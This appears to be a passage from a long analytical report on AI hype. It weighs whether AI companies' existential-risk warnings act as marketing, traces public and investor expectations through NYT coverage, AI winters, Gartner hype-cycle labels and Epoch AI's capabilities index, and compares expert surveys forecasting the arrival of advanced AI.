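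Critics and campaigners also respond to incentives. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, complains that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study whatever is newest and most hyped. Few people use these technologies yet, while older ones are doing harm now. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that people who leave AI companies and speak out against them can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Professional sceptics also have audiences, who may not want to hear that a product works.

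### Are warnings about AI a form of marketing?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Many commentators thought it was one, or at least that it worked like one. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the strongest version of this charge, arguing that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

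The idea predates this dispute. In a 2021 essay, Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' inflated claims but presents the promised wonders as dangers. A critic who says that a company's advertising can control minds, for example, has accepted the company's sales pitch. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (2025) similarly argue that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both wrongly assume that AI is a single autonomous force.

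Belsunces Gonçalves adds an explanation of why such claims last. He defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, which nobody can yet check. Deep hype can keep attracting money for many years without the working product that ordinary hype must soon produce. He argues that talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) helps venture capitalists present an extreme gamble as a moral duty. His paper, which he calls theoretical, rests on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. These are good evidence of how promoters argue, but they cannot establish whether investors paid more because of the warnings.

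Critics often answer three separate questions as if they were one: whether warnings bring in money, whether people make them for that reason, and whether they are true.

The evidence that warnings bring in money is mostly anecdotal. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* describes how OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous for general release. The company later released it, and the main result was greater curiosity about OpenAI's work. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The article also cites research going back to the 1940s in which people found an argument more persuasive if the speaker admitted its weaknesses, but admitting that a product has a flaw is very different from warning that it could kill its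 users.

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, makes this objection by imagining a salesman whose microwave oven might destroy the human race. He has some support in a March 2026 NBC poll, in which 57 per cent of respondents said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits (cited in Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*). But such polls can't separate the effect of the companies' warnings from that of job losses, cheating and energy use. Big Technology argues that the warnings would be a "massive failure" as marketing, because they invite political calls for pauses just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations.

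The companies' paid advertising is also evidence against the charge that their warnings are a sales pitch, because it offers customers help with everyday tasks. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including empowerment and efficiency. He nevertheless thinks the warnings help to sell the technology, intentionally or not, because investors who are paying for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful. Both observations could be correct, since the same warning could attract investors, frighten voters and have no effect on customers. A proper test would compare what investors paid for AI companies before and after prominent warnings, and account for the new products that often came out on the same day.

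AI companies did not invent the warnings about AI to sell their products. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic. Scientists had expressed similar fears decades earlier. A company could still use these old fears for a new purpose.

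People with no AI product to sell issue the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Smith also cites a 2023 survey of published AI researchers in which about a third of the 800 respondents he charts put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more. Most of these people cannot be advertising OpenAI or Anthropic. But they still have some stake in the warnings, because researchers gain status if their field seems important enough to threaten humanity. For a related reason, Bender objects when reporters treat people inside the industry as the natural experts and put its critics in a separate "sceptics box".

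Some warnings can also cost a company money. Fast Company reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos, which presumably meant turning away paying customers. Holding back a product is stronger evidence of sincere concern than a frightening interview, because the company gives up sales. How much stronger depends on how long the delay lasts and whether the model was otherwise ready to sell. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 probably cost it less, since it had no large business to lose in 2019. A company may also hold back a faulty model to avoid lawsuits rather than out of concern about human extinction.

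AI companies accuse each other of exaggerating danger to promote their products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the restrictions on Mythos as "fear-based marketing", but soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it too. Either OpenAI had adopted the marketing tactic Altman had just mocked, or the danger was real enough to justify the restrictions in both cases, and we can't tell which from the restrictions alone.

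Warnings can help an AI company with some audiences, and executives who are about to sell shares have a reason to stress how powerful their systems are. The evidence supports that much, but not the claim that marketing explains the warnings in general. A warning made for purely commercial reasons could still be true, and Hinton's estimate could be wrong despite his independence.

### Separating a claim from its speaker

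A forecaster can account for these incentives by asking whether the speaker would lose anything if the claim were wrong, and whether the claim would still be convincing if someone else had made it.

The consequences of a wrong forecast often depend on which way it is wrong. A company that calls its model safe may face lawsuits and lose customers if the model does serious damage. If it calls a harmless model dangerous, it may lose some sales and look foolish, as some people thought OpenAI did over GPT-2. Someone who predicts disaster by 2030 faces little penalty before then, and if they correctly predict extinction, nobody will be left to give them credit. They are easier to judge if they also make shorter-term predictions, such as how AI systems will perform in tests next year.

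In its announcement about Mythos, Anthropic said that the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. The companies that make those systems can examine the flaws themselves, so nobody has to trust Anthropic about them. Anthropic also said that the model was too dangerous to release. That claim depends on estimates of who would misuse the model and how quickly others could repair the flaws. Outsiders can examine such estimates only if Anthropic publishes them or somebody else makes their own.

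The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus treated Coxon's post similarly. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could report what people there were thinking. But he rejected the idea that AI might kill everyone within five years. Coxon's post is therefore reasonable evidence that some people building AI are afraid of it, but whether their fear is justified depends on arguments and test results that others can check.

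## Tracking public and investor expectations of AI

Nobody has kept a continuous record of what people expect from AI. Researchers reconstruct these expectations from newspaper articles, web searches, investment figures and opinion polls, but these sources often conflict.

Newspaper archives go back further than other records of public expectations of AI, but they record what journalists thought worth printing, and a technology can drop out of the news because it has become ordinary. Google Trends, the usual source for web searches, starts in 2004 and gives each month's searches as a percentage of the busiest month's, so it doesn't show how many people searched. It also counts a search for ChatGPT's login page the same as a search by someone worried about losing a job to it.

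Investment shows what people will risk money on, although they may be mistaken about what they are funding. Cross's 2020 Economist article, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, cites a venture capital fund's survey of European AI start-ups, 40 per cent of which did not seem to use any AI. Any total of "AI investment" that included those companies partly measured the appeal of the AI label to investors.

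Pollsters can ask people directly what they expect, but measuring a trend requires asking the same question year after year, and few pollsters asked about AI before the mid-2010s. What people say can also differ from what they do. In a November 2025 poll described in IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025), 45 per cent of respondents named an "AI bubble" as the top tail risk (an unlikely event that would do great damage). Around the same time, investors lent Meta $27 billion for AI through a single bond offering.

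### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". The search found just over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid online workers rated each one on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about AI's future and marked any hopes and fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz then dropped the paragraphs that weren't about AI, grouped the rest by article, and divided each year's count by the number of articles the newspaper published that year.

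AI's share of the coverage fell from 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. In a HackerNoon post, the researchers put the 2016 share at more than four times the 2009 share. Optimistic articles consistently outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. The second AI winter therefore appears mainly as a drop in coverage, and a researcher who tracked only the balance of tone could easily have missed it. Individual fears changed much more than that balance did. The fear that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, while the fear of losing control of AI took up more than three times as large a share of AI articles in recent years as in the 1980s.

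Tone is an imperfect measure of expectations. The scale counts people as pessimists whether they think AI has stalled or think humans will lose control of it, even though the second group expects far more of the technology. A newspaper can therefore become gloomier about AI because its writers expect more of it.

The workers agreed on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic only about 70 per cent of the time. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if one of the three workers ticked it. They checked this rule against their own reading of paragraphs about military uses and found that 81 per cent of the ticked paragraphs expressed the fear. Requiring two ticks removed the mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. They found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so the tripling is based on a small number of articles.

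It is unclear why coverage began to rise sharply in 2009, three years before the image recognition result that usually marks the start of the deep learning boom. Fast and Horvitz mention a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. If the story started the rise, attention grew partly because scientists had met to discuss AI's long-term effects, regardless of what AI systems could do at the time.

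Because one newspaper does not represent the public, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Fear of losing control rose similarly there, but this is only weak evidence that the newspaper reflected public opinion, because Reddit users read the news too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a later study that used an "AI anxiety index" to compare newspaper headlines before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Coverage increased and became more negative, and regional newspapers drove the rise in anxiety. The study used a different measure, so its results cannot simply be added to the earlier series.

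Fast and Horvitz could not extend their series further back because they had only short article summaries for 1956 to 1986. Just 40 of those summaries mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Evidence from the first AI boom and winter consists mostly of what prominent people said and what funders did.

### The first boom and the reports that ended it

In 1958, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The chess forecast came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

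Other researchers made equally bold predictions. Kahn (2025) recounts in *Is an 'AI winter' coming?* that Frank Rosenblatt told the New York Times in 1958 that his perceptrons would soon recognise people and call out their names. He thought instant translation was one more step away. A perceptron is a simple neural network, a program that learns a rule from examples. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who led the rival camp that wrote rules by hand, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

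Machine translation was the first of these promises to lose its funding. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised American government funders, concluded that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The technology had fallen far short of what its promoters claimed. Kahn writes that the National Research Council then stopped funding machine translation, after spending $20 million.

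The case against perceptrons was weaker than it looked. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot learn certain simple rules. Suppose a perceptron has two switches as inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 only when exactly one is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To answer 0 when both switches are off, *t* must be at least 0. To answer 1 when either switch is on alone, *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, because *t* is at least 0, so the perceptron wrongly answers 1 when both switches are on, whatever the weights.

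A second layer removes this limit. Some researchers were already experimenting with such networks, but nobody yet had a good way to train them. The proof covered only the simplest design, but most readers thought it applied to neural networks in general. As a result, American government funding for them largely ended, and work halted on the designs that eventually succeeded.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed British AI research for its public funders and concluded that many of its methods worked on toy problems but not on complex real-world ones. Britain cut its funding drastically, and by 1974 American funding was a fraction of what it had been in the 1960s. Part of the American decline was unrelated to research results, because in 1969 Congress had told the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund work with clear military applications, which excluded much of AI. The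 first AI winter thus began with real technical failures, but funders cut more than those failures justified.

### Expert systems, and progress during a winter

Business paid for much of the second boom. At its height, according to Kahn, nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, said they had deployed expert systems. By 1985 American companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on these systems. Some of the money went to LISP machines, computers built for the programming language in which many expert systems were written. Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, saw the danger and coined the term "AI winter" at a conference in 1984.

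The LISP machine business collapsed within a year of 1987, when Sun Microsystems began selling workstations that made the specialised machines unnecessary. Investors lost heavily because ordinary computers had improved. With expert systems, however, the technology itself had stalled. The systems handled routine cases well but failed badly on unusual ones, and the companies that maintained them gradually discovered that they could not write a rule for every exception.

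Neural networks were improving in the same years. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation, a method that traces errors back through the network and corrects each layer. Researchers soon built networks that read handwriting on cheques and kept an experimental car in its lane. They then ran short of data and computing power, and many engineers gave up on neural networks again. Kahn counts this as a third winter, but most histories treat it as part of the second.

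The number of AI winters depends on which branch of AI a historian follows. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs and redrew them on one scale, from −10 for each chart's coldest point to +10 for its hottest. The charts show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, but none mentions the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that programs could reason about them. Researchers were working on it enthusiastically in the second half of that period. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as many overlapping hype cycles, one for each technique, which fits the evidence better than a single line.

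### Disillusionment in 2020, 2024 and 2025

After 2012, neural networks trained on large collections of web data and run on chips designed for video games recognised images far better than earlier programs. Forecasts about AI also became more ambitious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and the consultancy PwC later predicted that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

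By 2020 Cross thought the excitement was fading. He wrote that self-driving cars were late and might never arrive, and that there was still a shortage of radiologists. Language systems produced "a shallow appearance of understanding", which would limit their usefulness. A Gartner analyst told him that 2020 could be the year AI started down the hype cycle. Cross expected an "autumnal breeze" rather than a full AI winter.

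Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures capability directly with an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The Capabilities Index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. In the original version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests.

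The index cannot show whether AI progress stalled in 2020, because its data begin in December 2021 and Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023. Other evidence suggests that progress continued. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, weeks before Cross's article appeared. That November, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Two famous successes do not measure the pace of a field, but they are hard to reconcile with a general stall. Cross was right that AI in cars and medicine would take longer than promised, but he was much less accurate about language systems, which became the centre of the next boom.

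Epoch AI has scores for the leading models in 2024 and 2025. The table compares the best score at the start and end of each period, so it leaves out weaker models released in between.

| Period | Best score at start | Best score at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2023 to end of August 2024 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.8 |
| End of August 2024 to end of August 2025 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 20.0 |
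| End of August 2025 to start of August 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.5 |

The Economist's "Artificial intelligence is losing hype", which estimated how often technologies recover from the trough, came out in August 2024, at the end of the slowest of these periods. There was some evidence then that the best models had hardly improved since GPT-4, but the slow pace did not continue into the next year. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The smaller of them, o1-mini, raised the best score to 136.6 within a month of the article.

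As Globaia explains, Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 20-point gain in the second row is true by definition, and only its comparison with the other rows is informative. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 121 to 130, so the first gain could be anywhere from 0 to 9 points. The gains also depend on where each period starts. If the second period began at the end of September 2024, its gain would be 13.4 points instead of 20. Epoch's estimate of a steady 14 points a year since September 2024 is a better summary than any single row.

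In August 2025 the mood turned again. Many users found GPT-5 disappointing after two years of anticipation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that some AI start-ups were grossly overvalued. An MIT study then reported that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilot projects had failed. By the end of the month, Kahn writes, a Bloomberg columnist had asked whether an AI winter had arrived, and The Telegraph had said one was coming.

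GPT-5 scored almost 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 points above the previous best model, o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The 2.5-point gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5 was meant to mark a leap, but companies had already released most of the improvement in small steps. Over the next eleven months, the best score rose by another 12.5 points, close to the existing trend.

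Kahn describes the MIT figure once as the share of pilots that fail and once as the share that fail to increase revenue. By the second description, a pilot that saved every employee an hour a week would count as a failure if sales stayed flat. Pilots also fail because staff ignore the new tool or the company's records are disorganized. The study was therefore evidence of how well companies were using AI in 2025, and only indirectly of what AI could do.

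Scores on Epoch's index may rise faster than usefulness in ordinary work, because AI companies train their models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. The index is good evidence that capabilities did not stall after August 2024 or August 2025, but investors cannot use it to judge whether the improvement was worth paying for. Two episodes are also too few to show that disillusionment never precedes a real slowdown.

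### Gartner's labels in 2026

AI spending did not fall with sentiment either. On 17 September 2025, amid the talk of an AI winter, Gartner (2025) estimated that global AI spending would reach nearly $1.5 trillion that year. In January, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 figure at $1.76 trillion and forecast growth of 44 per cent in 2026, to $2.52 trillion, even as it placed AI "in the Trough of Disillusionment throughout 2026". Gartner raised the growth forecast to 47 per cent in May, and TechCentral.ie reported in September that it had risen to 49.5 per cent.

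By September, Gartner was applying the trough label more narrowly, to generative AI. On 28 September, its Japanese branch published a chart of cloud computing and AI that used several other labels (ITmedia, 2026).

| Label | Where Gartner placed it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI (January) | Trough |
| Generative AI (September) | Trough |
| Frontier AI, agentic AI, physical AI (September, Japan) | Peak |
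| Retrieval-augmented generation (September, Japan) | Past the peak |
| Multi-agent systems, open-weight models (September, Japan) | First stage, before the peak |

Frontier AI means the most advanced models, agentic AI means systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and retrieval-augmented generation means having a model look up documents before it answers. These categories overlap heavily. The newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic is both generative and frontier AI, and when it books a flight it is also agentic AI. In September 2026, an analyst could place the same product in the trough or at the peak of the hype cycle, depending on which category they used. Japanese companies may differ somewhat from those elsewhere, but that hardly explains why one product would be at two stages.

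Gartner could reply that the trough refers to the mood among ordinary businesses, while technology companies do most of the spending. Its January figures partly support this. AI infrastructure, mainly servers, chips and data centres, accounted for $401 billion of the expected $771 billion increase. In May Gartner (2026) added that businesses had "yet to really flex their spending potential" and preferred small projects that improved efficiency. However, the January forecast also showed spending on AI software rising by 60 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with disillusionment. Gartner's own forecasts clearly contradict any reading of the trough as a sign that money would become scarce.

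Gartner changed its categories in September, adding AI agents and assistants for consumers, so the 49.5 per cent is not strictly comparable with January's 44. Some of the forecast increase in spending also reflects higher prices for the same equipment. ITPro's *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (2026) cites research from J.P. Morgan that the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, would rise by more than 400 per cent between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026.

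### What a financial crash would mean

In October 2026 Gartner warned that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs, in which companies lower the recorded value of things they own, by the end of 2030. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports Gartner's estimate that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030 if they keep to their current pace. Data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover this spending and their financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, about 42 per cent of that. It also predicts that over 80 per cent of "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI, will stop operating independently by 2030.

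Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* reports that in the week of the warning, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 4 per cent and the AI cloud company CoreWeave fell over 25 per cent. Investors were already nervous, so the warning does not fully explain these falls. A month later, Gartner forecast that AI spending would rise by another 47.5 per cent in 2027, to about $4 trillion. The two forecasts are compatible because companies can keep spending heavily on investments that will not earn back their cost.

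Even if the warning proves right, the write-downs would not show that AI had stopped improving. Suppose a neocloud buys servers for $100 million and expects to rent them out for $30 million a year over five years. After two years, a new chip does the same work for half the cost, and rents drop to $15 million a year. The servers are still worth $60 million in the company's accounts but will bring in only $45 million over the remaining three years. Ignoring running costs and interest, the company must write off $15 million. Its customers, meanwhile, can buy twice as much computing for the same money, and the AI systems they run may still be improving.

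Something similar happened to LISP machines, and Kahn suggests it could happen again if small, cheap models come to match the large ones that companies are building data centres for. A Gartner analyst expects that most providers won't recover their investment before the current generation of AI chips is replaced. Investors can also lose money because competition drives prices down or because they borrowed too much, neither of which makes a model less capable.

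A crash could still slow progress, as the loss of funding did after 1969, because companies that cannot raise money buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. Test results from new models would show within months whether progress had slowed.

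## Tracking how experts' dates for advanced AI move

AI researchers read the same headlines as everyone else, so public enthusiasm could affect their forecasts. If hype drove their dates for advanced AI, they would move them earlier after each celebrated success and later after each disappointment, regardless of what the systems could do. Researchers who followed the evidence would also move their dates earlier after a real advance. ChatGPT's release in 2022 was both celebrated and a real advance, so a forecaster who chose an earlier date that winter could have been responding to the enthusiasm or to the advance itself.

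Later revisions are more informative, because hype overshoots and people who follow it tend to reverse their forecasts. People who weigh evidence well also change their minds, but not in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who knew that next month's evidence would raise a probability should raise it today. One test of this is to add up the squares of a forecaster's changes to the probability of a yes-or-no event, up to the final outcome. If the forecaster starts at *p* and responds correctly to the evidence, the sum will on average be *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 from a start of 50 per cent. Someone who goes from 50 to 80 to 30 to 70 per cent has already reached 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.50. One such case could be bad luck, but many would suggest overreaction. The published series of AI forecasts are too short for this test, and their questions change too often.

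Dates that keep receding are ambiguous too. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in each year until it arrives. The chance of AI within the next 20 years is then always even, so in 1970 the forecaster will say 1990, and in 1990 they will say 2010, without having changed their mind. After 60 years without AI, though, they should start to doubt the 3.4 per cent, because it implied only a one-in-eight chance of waiting that long.

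### Published predictions since 1950

The old joke that AI is always 20 years away has some support. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone dated only a less-than-human or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

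The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They had expected this, because experts learn best from quick feedback, which people predicting human-level AI don't get.

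They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, perhaps because they hope it will save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support the law. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also thinks the law has little effect on AI forecasts. It sees weak evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead and little sign that a bias causes this.

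The comparison of experts with non-experts, however, rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts points out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions. Their 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", meaning that the prediction relied on unexplained expert judgement. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree they made a mistake.

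Armstrong then compared four groups of predictors.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster persists in every group except the last, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People working on AGI expected it soonest, possibly because those who thought it was centuries away chose other work.

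The same kind of selection affects the whole database, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the early 1970s, and Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered his survey as a single prediction. The survey covered far more people than the few who made public predictions in that period, and most respondents apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The famous early predictions about AI may therefore have been more optimistic than most researchers' opinions.

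### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce this selection by inviting everyone who published at certain conferences. The main series began in 2016 and concerns high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its researchers combine the answers into one probability curve, and the "median year" is the year that curve reaches 50 per cent.

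The table's 2019 figures come from a separate survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The other medians come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. That round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026.

| Survey | Researchers | What machines must do | Median year | Years to go |
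|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | As in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |

In these surveys, the median forecast date hardly moved for the first six years, so the expected wait shortened as time passed. The median then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. This pattern does not fit the joke that AI is always 20 years away.

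Experts' dates for advanced AI do not appear to have moved closer as excitement about neural networks grew in the first years of the deep learning boom. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a 2012–13 survey that put the median between 2040 and 2050, well before the 2061 median from 2016. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and also found that dates had moved later since 2016. These surveys asked different people about different definitions, so the later dates may not mean that researchers became more cautious.

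The jump after 2022 is the most likely to reflect hype, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the organisers also expanded the survey from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023, so some of the 12-year jump may come from the new respondents.

The December 2024 survey is a better test of whether hype shapes forecasts, because it came after that summer's disillusionment with AI. Researchers' median date moved five years earlier, when it should have moved later if they were following the press. They may have been responding to that autumn's reasoning models. Investors were also still spending heavily, so the mood was mixed.

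The survey's organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, before they removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. These researchers may have better information about what is coming, but they also have more to gain from optimism.

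### The same people, three years later

Forecasts can differ between surveys because different people responded, even if nobody changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues therefore went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from both years. The group's median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. Since three years had passed, the expected wait had grown by 11 years. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant.

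The new respondents in 2019 gave almost the same median date as those in 2016, but their question described less capable machines. If opinion had not changed, the easier target should have produced an earlier date. Together with the panel results, this suggests that researchers may have become slightly more cautious about the long-term goal shortly before the press became disillusioned with AI in 2020.

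Yet several of their nearer dates moved earlier. In 2016, respondents expected an AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059. In 2019, they expected it by 2034, possibly because language models had improved so much in between. A general change of mood would have moved nearer and more distant dates in the same direction. Researchers seem more likely to have responded to progress in language without concluding that machines would soon do everything.

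### How the question changes the answer

Researchers can ask for a date in two ways. A "fixed-years" question asks how likely the machine is to exist in, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. A "fixed-probabilities" question asks how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered the second version gave waits that were 57 per cent shorter. If the first version produced a wait of 40 years, the second would produce about 17. That 23-year difference is larger than the 19-year shift in the median from 2061 to 2042.

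If organisers give each version to about half the respondents in every survey, the effect changes the dates but largely cancels out of the trend. It matters much more when someone compares two surveys that used different versions.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. In the December 2024 survey, researchers who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 2098, which is 56 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do the tasks that make up every job. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of laboratory tests when they read "task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "occupation". The occupation date also moved earlier,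 from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, so the recent trend toward earlier dates appears with both wordings.

The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Zhang and colleagues' method changes the 2016 median from 2061 to 2058. Their curves also assume that the machines will eventually arrive, so they can't fully represent the view of someone who thinks the machines may never arrive. A three-year difference matters little beside a shift of 19 years, but it is larger than the change between 2016 and 2022.

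### Metaculus and the expert panel

Forecasts that people update more often move in a less orderly way. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast dated events, has a question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI" system. The forecast date moved later during 2025 and 2026, even though the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising. The question's conditions may be part of the reason. A single system must pass for human in conversation, do well in tests of common sense and school mathematics, and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge within a set amount of play. Companies have little commercial reason to build one system that does all four, so the date can move later while AI improves at more profitable work. The date also has to move later when an event that forecasters expect soon does not happen, even if they learn nothing else.

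The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of these experts and the public. In 2026 the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. This condition makes the date earlier. If the experts gave arrival before 2100 an 80 per cent chance, the chance of arrival by 2050 would be half of that, 40 per cent, and would reach 50 per cent some years later. The difference between 2050 and the researcher survey's 2042 therefore does not show that experts had become more sceptical.

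The panel has also had a wording problem, in a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Members had to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality in 2030. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the institute had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, and the institute agreed to correct this. The critic also doubted that the answers were probabilities at all. A member might be 90 per cent sure that rapid progress would be the most popular choice, but expect only 60 per cent of colleagues to choose it. Such an answer is partly a prediction of experts' mood in 2030.

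### The AI Futures Project's round trip

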